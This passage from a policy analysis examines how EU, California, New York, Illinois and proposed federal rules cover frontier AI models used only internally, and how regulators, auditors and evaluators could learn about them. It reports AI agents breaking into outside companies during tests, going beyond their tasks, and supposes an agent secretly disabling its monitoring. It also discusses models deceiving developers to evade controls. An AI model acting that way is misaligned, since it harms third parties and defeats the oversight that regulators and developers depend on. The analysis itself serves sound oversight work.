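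Kwon and Casper argue that the Act would nonetheless cover most models that a company puts to work internally in the EU. Their argument has four steps:

1. Staff rarely use a bare model. The company connects it to tools, code and computers, which makes it part of an AI system.
2. When the company starts using that system for its own work in the EU, it puts the system into service.
3. Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, treats a model as placed on the market once its provider has built it into a system and put that system into service.
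4. The duties for general-purpose models therefore apply, although no customer has used the model.

This conclusion looks too strong, because Recital 97 also says that a developer should not owe these duties for a model it uses purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It is unclear whether an agent that helps to build next year's chatbot is essential to a product. The developer could argue that it would have built the chatbot anyway, only more slowly, and the Commission could answer that the agent wrote most of the code. Recitals help courts to interpret a law but are not binding, and no court is known to have decided the question.

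The Act also has two exemptions for research. The first covers AI that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think it applies to models built to study AI safety but not to an agent that speeds up the development of commercial models. The second covers research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts a system into service. Kwon and Casper read this exemption as ending when the company starts using the system for real work, even internally, but that moment can be hard to identify.

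The second exemption matters for the Commission's inquiries into the break-ins of July 2026, since OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI meant the test to stay inside a sandbox, so it can argue that the exemption applies. The Commission could reply that the agents attacked a real company.

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing the Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or of learning that it will. Developers plan their computing in advance, so the notice may be due before training ends. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secret protections, so the public could in principle learn of a model this way. However, the Act defines the provider of a model as a company that places it on the market, so a developer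 with no plans to supply a model in the EU could argue that it owes no notice.

Companies that sign the voluntary code of practice take on more duties before release. They must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development. They must also report serious incidents, such as a major cybersecurity breach, even if they never release the model. According to Kwon and Casper, though, they have to submit detailed reports on a model's capabilities and test results only when they place it on the market. For a purely internal model, the Commission mainly receives a general description of the company's safety procedures. Signatories also set their own levels of acceptable risk, and one could decide that a model used only by its staff needs weaker protections.

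### California, New York and Illinois

The California, New York and Illinois laws share much of their wording, which California enacted first in *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025). New York revised its RAISE Act to match California's law more closely, in a bill printed in January (New York State Senate, 2026). Governor Hochul signed the final version on 27 March (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July (Levi, Ridgway et al., *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

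All three laws cover models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys such a model. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A single customer is enough, so the duty applies even without a consumer product. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview was therefore probably a deployment under California's law.

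Large developers (those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year) have further duties that apply before deployment. They must publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use, and how they protect the weights of unreleased models. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

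The laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition applies only if the model contributes by giving expert help with a weapon such as a biological one, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. It covers risks from developing, storing and using a model as well as deploying it.

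| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Filing from 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Large developers must file before developing a model | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Who can change the three-month schedule for summaries | The developer | The developer, if the state agrees | The developer, if the state agrees |
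| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Protection for whistleblowers in the law | Yes | No | Yes |
| Highest penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The filing requirement applies earlier than any other duty in these laws. A large developer may not develop a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains a similar rule. But the statement covers the company's name, offices, owners and contacts, and need not mention any models. A developer that fails to file risks a fine of $1,000 a day, which is trivial for a company with half a billion dollars in revenue.

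The revenue threshold makes duties for internal models depend on commercial success. A company could raise billions of dollars, train a frontier model and use it only for research. If the company and its affiliates sold little, the states would not require a framework or summaries of risk from internal use from it. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, and California and Illinois would still forbid it from retaliating against certain employees who reported dangers. Legislators probably chose the threshold to spare small companies, and it has few drawbacks while the leading developers all have large revenues. It would matter much more if a company kept its best model for internal use and sold nothing.

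#### Which incidents developers must report

Developers must report a critical safety incident whether or not they have released the model, but the definition is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and theft of weights or loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

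The break-in at Hugging Face may not have met this definition. It is not known to have injured anyone, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the part about deception could apply. OpenAI's agents got round the company's controls, but the state would also have to show that they used deception against OpenAI, that the episode revealed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and that the test was not designed to provoke such behaviour. This may help explain why California's lawsuit relies on older laws about unfair business practices and public nuisance.

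#### Who sees the reports

The public sees very little of what developers must report before release. An earlier version of California's bill would have made risk assessments for internal models public, but an amendment made them confidential, according to a California Legislature analysis. The same analysis describes other amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The final law exempts incident reports from public records requests because publishing them could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident.

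Other officials may also get little information. New York's law expressly lets its office share the internal-use summaries with other government bodies. The equivalent passages in the California and Illinois laws mention incident reports but not those summaries. All three states will publish yearly reports with anonymised information about incidents, starting with California in 2027. A legislator who wanted to know how companies use their unreleased models would learn little from a count of incidents.

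#### Audits in Illinois

Of the three states, only Illinois requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the rules on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on site and can restrict note-taking.

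The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Under the Illinois General Assembly's final text, the state's emergency agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. The auditor may therefore know much more about an internal model than the officials who enforce the law.

This kind of audit checks whether a company followed the framework it wrote for itself, so passing does not establish that a model is safe. If the framework promises only a light review before staff start using a new model, a light review is enough to pass. The audit is still better than no outside check, and a company that publishes a weak framework exposes itself to criticism.

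### Kwon and Casper's three gaps

In January 2026, Kwon and Casper identified three gaps in how these laws and one federal bill treat internal use: unclear scope, assessments at fixed points, and missing information. The final New York text and the Illinois law, which came later, narrow only some of these gaps.

#### Unclear scope

California's law requires a large developer's framework to cover how the developer reviews risks before deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". The law doesn't define "extensively", which could refer to the number of staff, the hours of use or how much the company relies on the results. New York kept the phrase in its amended law and Illinois copied it, so the term is unclear in all three states.

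This word applies to only one item in the framework, so Kwon and Casper go further than the texts do when they treat it as the threshold for regulating internal use. The framework must also cover how the developer assesses and manages risk from any internal use, and the duty to send summaries has no such qualifier either. A company that called its use "limited" would still have to meet both requirements. It would mainly gain some freedom over when to carry out its first review.

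New York can most easily settle what "extensively" means, because its law gives the new office general power to make rules and consider additional reporting requirements. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to three definitions every year, but "extensively" is not one of them. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects how California implements its law to affect AI governance elsewhere, and two states have already copied much of the law's wording.

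#### Assessments at fixed points

A law can require an assessment before release because a release happens on a known date. An internal model may have no such date, and it can change every week. Kwon and Casper give the example of a company that assesses a system in January, then trains it further and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the system may be much more capable, but if the company considered each change minor, none would have triggered a new disclosure. The EU's code is meant to avoid this by requiring an update when a model's capabilities change materially, for instance through new tools, but the developer still decides what counts as material.

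Quarterly summaries can also arrive too late. California's law was already in force when Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview, 42 days before the company announced it. Because the summaries cover three months, one filed on time could still have reached the state after the announcement. Officials did hear of the model before the announcement, but through private warnings from Anthropic.

The Illinois audits do little about this because they happen only once a year. But an auditor can check whether the company followed its own criteria for reassessing a model during that year. Staff may be less willing to describe a series of large changes as minor if they know someone will check.

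#### Missing information

Regulators usually establish that a law applies to an activity before demanding documents about it. Kwon and Casper point out that for internal models, the company holds the facts that would show whether the law applies, such as the amount of computing and the model's uses. The regulator can't demand those facts until it has shown that the law applies. Even the quarterly summaries leave out the underlying test data, so officials must largely take the company's word for what they contain.

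The filing rules in New York and Illinois partly solve the problem of finding the companies. This is easier than finding out which models a known company is using and what those models can do, because few companies can afford to train a model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The Illinois audits are the biggest change since January because they will give someone outside the company a right to see unredacted material about internal use. Illinois also protects employees who report dangers, while New York's final law still contains no such protection.

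#### Why laws wait for release

According to Kwon and Casper, the gaps exist partly because legislators borrowed from product regulation, which assumes that a company develops something before selling it and that the danger comes from customers' use. There is a reasonable case for keeping release as the main trigger for legal duties, since release is easy to define and prove. Researchers also try many models that they later abandon, and having to document each one could slow useful work, including safety research. Extra reports about secret models would also give spies more to steal.

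These are good reasons to keep early duties light, but not to delay all of them until release, because theft, misuse and break-ins like the one at Hugging Face can happen before then. Legislators in all three states partly accepted this and required developers to address risks from internal use, but they were less willing to make developers show their evidence.

### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed federal rules, but none has become law. The proposals differ in how strict they are and how early they would apply to a model, and the strictest would not always apply earliest.

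The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and even weights on request. According to Kwon and Casper, this duty could apply to a system built for internal research, even though enforcement would have to wait for release. The department would also need to know whom to ask, so a company could break the rule for years before anyone noticed. This objection is strongest for companies the department has never heard of, since the department could send regular requests to the few well-known developers without knowing about any particular model.

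The FRONTIER Act began as part of a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the draft and introduced its frontier-model rules as a separate bill on 23 July 2026, with four cosponsors from both parties. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that this took only seven weeks. The bill came two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face break-in, but the draft was older, so the break-in can't explain how the proposal began.

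Mythos Preview is a better explanation. According to LawAI, a legal research organisation, Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would support a bill overriding state AI laws. Trahan wrote that the announcement of the model's cyber capabilities moved her to support the draft. A model that the public could not use therefore helped produce one of the main federal proposals on AI.

The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* explains that the draft would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a permanent legal basis, with $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. The center would evaluate AI systems and license private "independent verification organizations". Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft's definitions with those in California and New York. Under the draft, a critical safety incident would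 not have to cause actual harm, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face might be easier to include. But the definition leaves out models that deceive their developers to avoid monitoring, the part of the state laws that seems closest to that case. The draft also excludes developers with revenue of $50 million or less, so it would not cover a company that trained a frontier model but sold almost nothing.

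*The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the news outlet Transformer, compares three major proposals, including the revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so Obernolte's original aim of replacing them has largely disappeared.

| Proposal | What sets it apart | When it would affect a model |
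|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The government could demand code, data and weights | During development, but with enforcement only at release |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | No binding federal safety standards | When the government evaluates the model or blocks it as dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | The government must approve an advanced model | Before release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators work inside AI companies | Potentially during internal use |

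Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get permission before releasing an advanced model. That requirement would not by itself affect a model that the company never releases, and it could give the company a reason to keep using a model internally while it waits. The SAFE AI Act would place evaluators where they could see a model while only the company's staff were using it. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The bill is apparently the proposal that three House members outlined in November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a press release from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office.

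Developers are trying to influence the result. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is today.

### One model under every regime

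Suppose a company with $2 billion in yearly revenue trains a model with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. From January to June 2028, only its researchers in San Francisco, New York and Chicago use the model as an agent to write code and run experiments. Nothing goes wrong, and in July the company offers the model to customers. By then the main duties in all three state laws will be in effect.

Biden's executive order would have been the first to apply to this model. The company would have had to notify the government when it planned the training run and later report the results of its safety tests. Trump's order of June 2026 set up only voluntary testing, so the company could decline to take part.

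The company's duties under EU rules depend on its plans and on where its staff work. The model exceeds the Act's threshold by a factor of twenty, so a company that plans to sell it in Europe should notify the Commission around the time of training. If researchers in Paris also used the model, the company would have the full duties for models with systemic risk under Kwon and Casper's reading of Recital 97, unless the exception for purely internal processes applied.

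In each of the three states, the company must have a public framework and, on the normal schedule, send two confidential summaries, one for each quarter. The first might arrive three months after the researchers started using the model. The laws don't require the summary to name the model or list everything it can do. If the company did no assessment in those months, it would have nothing to summarise, but it might have broken the promises in its framework.

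| Regime | What the company owes during the six months | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order, had it survived | Reports on security and safety tests, after earlier ones on training | Federal government | No report required |
| EU, no staff there | Notice of the model's size, if the company plans to sell it in the EU | European Commission | Possibly an entry on a list of models |
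| EU, staff there use the model | Possibly the full duties for models with systemic risk | European Commission | No detailed test results required |
| California | Framework; two summaries | Office of Emergency Services | The framework |
| New York | Company filing; framework; two summaries | Office in the Department of Financial Services | The framework and the company's name |
| Illinois | Company filing; framework; two summaries; yearly audit | Emergency Management Agency; the attorney general also gets the redacted audit | The framework, the company's name and a redacted audit report |

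The Illinois audit could take place at any time in 2028, so its results might appear after the model went on sale. In July the company would have to publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments. Until then, the states would not require the company to disclose publicly that the model existed.

The federal proposals would change this to different degrees. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Department of Energy could ask for the weights in January if it knew or suspected the model existed. The MONITOR Act would require the company to get approval before July, but not before its researchers started work. The FRONTIER Act would probably do little to restrict the researchers unless the government judged the model dangerous. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators inside the company might see the model from its first day of use.

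The result would also change if, in February, the agent secretly disabled the software that monitored it. If this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, the company would have 72 hours to tell New York and Illinois and 15 days to tell California. If the company wrongly considered the risk unchanged, it might report nothing, and the states would have no obvious way to find out.

Suppose the company had the same model but no product and almost no revenue. The three states would not require a filing, framework, summaries or audit from it during the six months, even though its researchers would be doing the same work.

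## How overseers could learn about unreleased systems

The missing information creates what Kwon and Casper call a circular problem, in which a regulator can't demand facts about an unreleased model without already having some of them. If a company says it has nothing the law covers, the regulator has no good way to dispute that.

A law can make companies report unreleased systems before anyone asks about them. Officials can also get information from people company managers don't control, such as employees, victims and inspectors.

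### Nuclear inspectors and drug trials

Regulators in some other industries get information early, when people know least about the risks. Kwon and Casper point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at nuclear plants, with real-time access to monitoring data. Drug companies must send the Food and Drug Administration detailed plans before they test a new drug on people, and results as the trials go on.

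The nuclear comparison fails because inspectors know where to find a reactor, which is large, stays in one place and can't be built without a licence. A developer can copy an AI model to another data centre. Inspectors at a nuclear plant also monitor quantities with known safe limits, such as temperature and pressure, but no instrument gives a similar reading for a model's ability to deceive its developer.

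A drug trial has a start date, a written plan and a compound that stays the same throughout, while staff may come to rely on a model gradually as it changes. Drug companies also have a strong reason to file, since they can't sell a drug without approval. A company that never plans to sell its model would lose no sales by staying silent. The first test on people also has no clear equivalent for a model. OpenAI meant its July test to involve nobody outside the company, but its agents broke into Hugging Face.

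Stix and colleagues looked for closer comparisons, focusing mainly on biological agents and toxins, new chemicals and new pesticides, which can also spread quickly and do irreversible harm. Rules on dangerous pathogens can apply to a laboratory that keeps them only for research, so these rules are a better precedent for internal use of AI systems than rules that apply only once a product is sold.

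### Regular reports on internal use

California, New York and Illinois require companies to summarize the risks of internal use, but these summaries contain only the company's own conclusions, and two companies may reach theirs in very different ways. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the policy research institute IAPS, proposes a common standard that would suit three regulatory frameworks. The standard would make reports easier to compare and save companies some duplicate work, but officials would still have to trust the contents.

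In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. DiMolfetta (2026) reported the proposal in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, while a federal task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with developers.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, models its disclosure proposal on US securities law, which requires listed companies to file quarterly reports and announce certain important events within days. A frontier developer would likewise tell the federal government every quarter how far it had automated its research. If automation changed materially between reports, the company would have four business days after discovering the change to file a notice.

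The filings would mainly contain figures that an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power used for autonomous work and the share of agents' output that a person examines. Companies' own estimates, such as how many hours of human research the agents' work is equivalent to, would only supplement these figures. Developers would also report whether human reviewers have enough time and information to judge the agents' work, and whether the reviewers can intervene before others build on it.

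Suppose a company's agents produce 10,000 results in one quarter and people check 200 of them, or 2 percent. In the next quarter the agents produce 40,000 results and people still check 200, so the rate falls to 0.5 percent. An official could see from these rates that people were checking a smaller share of the results, without learning what the experiments were about. The official couldn't tell whether the company had stopped checking trivial results or important ones, so officials would sometimes need to ask for more information.

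Such reports may not settle how dangerous automated research is. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, warns that new data may not bring experts to agree on whether progress will accelerate or level off, because they start from different assumptions about how AI research works. CSET still favours collecting indicators more systematically, because existing evidence is not good enough to measure or forecast automation. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* supports some early policy action despite the uncertainty, partly because disruption from AI could otherwise provoke a backlash and badly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres.

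### Registering developers and reporting training runs

New York and Illinois require companies to register. Officials can learn from the register which companies to watch, but not which models those companies have. A register is more useful if duties attach to the company, because they then apply even if the regulator doesn't know about a particular model. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) gave a different reason for focusing on companies. It recommended in May that reviews target developers because what a system can do depends on the software around the model and the computing power behind it, as well as on the model itself.

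A law that defines developers too narrowly can leave a company off the register. The three states exempt low-revenue companies from most duties on internal use, however capable their models are. The August blueprint instead covers any company that has started training a model with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations and has spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. A company with a frontier model would therefore have to report even if it had no product.

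President Biden's 2023 order required notices of large training runs. Such notices can reach officials before the model exists. Officials can also partly check them against other evidence, because training on this scale takes a great many chips, and the companies that supply the chips and electricity know about it.

The main weakness is that computing power is an imperfect guide to capability. Stix and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations by using about 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> a year later and 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> after two years, far below the threshold. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the regulator to review the threshold on a fixed schedule and eventually define frontier models by what they can do.

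Kwon and Casper suggest another possible trigger, the total computing power that a company uses to run a model after training it. The duties would begin once staff use pushed that total past a threshold, whether the company called the use research or deployment. The threshold would be easy to apply but might not reflect the risk a model poses. A model that sorted millions of emails could cross it long before one that staff occasionally asked to design cyberattacks.

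### Incident reports and whistleblowers

A company can report an incident only after noticing it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company disclosed three break-ins in July after a search that missed some runs in which a model had internet access. Staff came across those runs in August while gathering records for METR, and found a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January. A law requiring a report within 72 hours of discovery would not have made Anthropic report that break-in during the seven months before staff found it.

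Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The company found no further incidents of similar or worse severity. Officials could hardly run such a search themselves, and in this case they would have to rely on one AI model's assessment of what other models had done.

Legislators must also decide which incidents companies have to report. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) cites a report that AI companies are investigating tens of thousands of cases in which their experiments went wrong. If companies had to report all of them, officials might overlook the few that matter. But a definition limited to catastrophic risk could exclude early warnings such as the agents' message boards at OpenAI. Officials could instead collect brief notices of minor incidents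 and investigate only the serious ones. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI argues that voluntary reports have proved insufficient and has called for mandatory reports combined with a power to investigate.

Employees can report practices that have not yet caused an incident. California requires large developers to give certain employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally, with monthly updates on the company's investigation. Its protections cover staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who notices a danger while doing other work may not be protected.

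Kwon and Casper note that even a protected employee must recognise the problem, understand that it matters to a regulator and accept some risk to their career. They also think insiders may be the only reliable source of information about violations. But if AI agents take over more of the work, there will be fewer insiders to notice them.

### Outside evaluators

In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and would report incidents. Amodei said Anthropic would grant this access whether or not other companies did.

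METR's earlier work shows that what evaluators can learn depends heavily on the kind of access they get. Before Mythos 5's public release in June, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and received a little other information from Anthropic. METR thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but the tasks were not hard enough to establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities.

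In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's claim that misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. The review, published by METR, used only the internal version of Anthropic's report, not the company's systems or records.

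The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July 2026. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to safeguards or alignment training, so the reassurance will weaken as models improve. The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

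The reviewers could not establish that the models were safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They had only the report, so they could not check whether its examples were typical of what happened inside the company.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it. It removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Still, under such terms the public sees only the reviews that a company allows, so a published review is weaker evidence than one the company could not veto.

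METR had more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic shared the private report and extensive non-public data. Anthropic could still remove non-public information, but METR could tell readers when this happened and whether the conclusions depended on the missing material. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. An official who read only a summary calling the risk "low" could have missed the second judgment.

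The blogger SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to check it, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. SE Gyges notes that an accountant with similar ties might not be allowed to do an audit.

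METR has criticised Anthropic despite these ties. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covered an earlier report from February, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. The objection about authority is stronger, because METR can publish a criticism if its agreement allows but can't make Anthropic stop using a model.

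The reviews in October and November also took place months after the models came into use. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies describe a model's capabilities, test results and safeguards before internal deployment and share this information with selected staff and government agencies. An outside evaluator could then check the description before staff start using the model. But Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for only 24 hours before giving it to staff, which would leave an outside evaluator little time for testing.

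A pilot study took place closer to the start of internal use. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed agents working inside four participating companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, between 16 February and 16 March. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview during that period, on 24 February. Evaluators with regular access could therefore learn of such a model weeks before a leak or an announcement, if the company included it in the study.

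A scheduled report can also reveal an unreleased model to the public, without a leak or accident. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers an internal model called Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. But Anthropic decided how much to disclose.

### Government staff inside companies

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. The August blueprint would give this role to a government team modelled on the Federal Reserve's permanent supervision of the largest banks. A second team would test the models. Tests can show that a model crossed a danger threshold and the company did not respond, while embedded inspectors can find out that the company never ran the tests it promised.

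Under the blueprint, government examiners would check whether a developer followed its safety framework and whether the framework was good enough. The audits that Illinois will require check only whether the developer followed it. Private auditors could eventually help check compliance, but the government would always judge whether the framework was adequate. Examiners would rotate between companies, and restrictions on moving between jobs in government and at the companies would make them less tempted to go easy on a possible future employer.

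Examiners can do little if no rule covers what they find. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Brennan Center for Justice, 2026), Toh argues that safeguards must address risky private uses of advanced models as well as public releases. MacCarthy and Beier make the same argument, citing the summer's break-ins, which happened before any third party had access to the models.

MacCarthy and Beier want policymakers to oversee the development of scientifically based protocols for AI research. Inspectors could use these to check specific things, such as whether a test environment is cut off from the internet. But a protocol could become outdated quickly, so inspectors would need the freedom to report dangers it doesn't cover. The August blueprint would require examiners to report any imminent risk of severe harm, even if neither the federal standards nor the company's framework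 covered it.

The United States doesn't have enough staff for such a system. Its testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CNN reported that it had roughly 30 employees and an annual budget of less than $15 million. Even if every employee were an inspector, there would be only about six for each of the five companies that have testing agreements with the centre.

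The agreements provide for evaluations before deployment, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). But neither the companies nor other federal agencies have any legal duty to act on the results, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out. CAISI's staff include some of the strongest technical experts in Washington, yet their evaluations seem to have had little influence on what happened to the models.

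### The US testing centre's independence

An inspector also needs some independence from politicians, who may want a particular model released or held back. In November 2026, two former officials speaking anonymously told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The White House did not respond to specific questions about CAISSI.

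Other reports describe closer White House control. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal story that administration officials told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented an executive order. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (October 2026) relays a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. The centre has no permanent leader. One director lost the job within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months.

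Critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. That might give its work the influence it now lacks, but an informal arrangement is a poor way to get it. If a finding disappears, outsiders can't easily tell whether scientists changed their minds or a political official intervened. A formal role with published reports would make interference easier to notice.

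### Leaks, delays and political control

Kwon and Casper think that companies have legitimate trade secrets to protect and that trusted intermediaries would need secure buildings, expert staff and strict rules. They add that banking, nuclear power and the drug industry have managed similar problems. AI Frontiers likewise calls for both oversight and protection against rival companies, hackers and foreign governments.

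The harm from a leak depends on what companies hand over. A competitor would have some interest in the share of computing power used by agents, but a thief with a model's weights could run the model. Officials could collect the usage figures routinely and examine the weights only on the company's premises. CNN reports that some officials would rather route testing through the NSA when the findings could be dangerous. Others object that the agency's rules for sensitive information would complicate the work.

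Testing can cause harm too. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5, it deliberately gave the model internet access, as was its normal practice at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the task in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Government evaluators therefore need to meet the same containment standards as the companies they inspect.

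Reporting takes up researchers' time, but their work stops only if they must wait for approval. A 30-day outside review before each internal deployment would have kept Mythos Preview from Anthropic's staff until 26 March, the day of the leak, while quarterly filings would not have delayed its use. Under a proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation, the government could halt development or internal use in an emergency, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless officials asked a court to extend it.

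Reporting requirements are harder on small companies, which have fewer people to fill in forms. The August blueprint avoids most of this burden with its $100 million spending threshold, though a company just above it would still have far fewer staff than Google. Secrecy can also disadvantage smaller firms. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported their complaints about the unpublished federal testing framework, which critics feared might let officials quietly decide who gets a head start.

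The James Madison Institute, a think tank, argues that any regulatory choke point will eventually become a tool of political power, even if its designers mean well. It would rather have companies voluntarily share new models with the testing centre. Its argument is a serious objection to permits, since an official could delay a model for political reasons. The argument applies less to a duty to report, although an official could still leak information or use it to pressure a company.

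The danger remains under a voluntary system. Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases based on unspecified criteria. If so, officials already had considerable power without the limits a law could impose, such as published standards and prompt court review.

### Channels that work without publicity

Some of these channels can start working before anyone outside the company has heard of the model. Others depend on the public, or at least need publicity when officials or companies do nothing.

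| Channel | Can it work without publicity? | When publicity matters |
|---|---|---|
| Regular reports | Yes | When officials ignore what they receive |
| Registration | Yes | When outsiders know of a company missing from the register |
| Training-run notices | Yes | When a company fails to file and others have seen signs of the training |
| Incident reports | Yes, if the company notices and reports honestly | When only the victim knows |
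| Whistleblowers | Yes, if an agency will listen | When the agency does nothing |
| Outside evaluators | Partly, if the company accepts their advice | When they have no legal power |
| Government staff in companies | Yes, if they have authority to act | When politicians suppress their findings |

A private channel informs only the officials who use it, so it would do little to change what legislators discuss unless some of the information also reached them.

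The August blueprint would keep the filings on automated research confidential, but companies would publish summaries of the part about safety, evaluation and oversight. The government would also publish a yearly report combining the companies' figures. This would let a legislative committee follow how far companies had automated their research without learning the details of any experiment. But because the rules would cover only a handful of developers, the government would have to combine the figures carefully to avoid revealing what any one company was doing.
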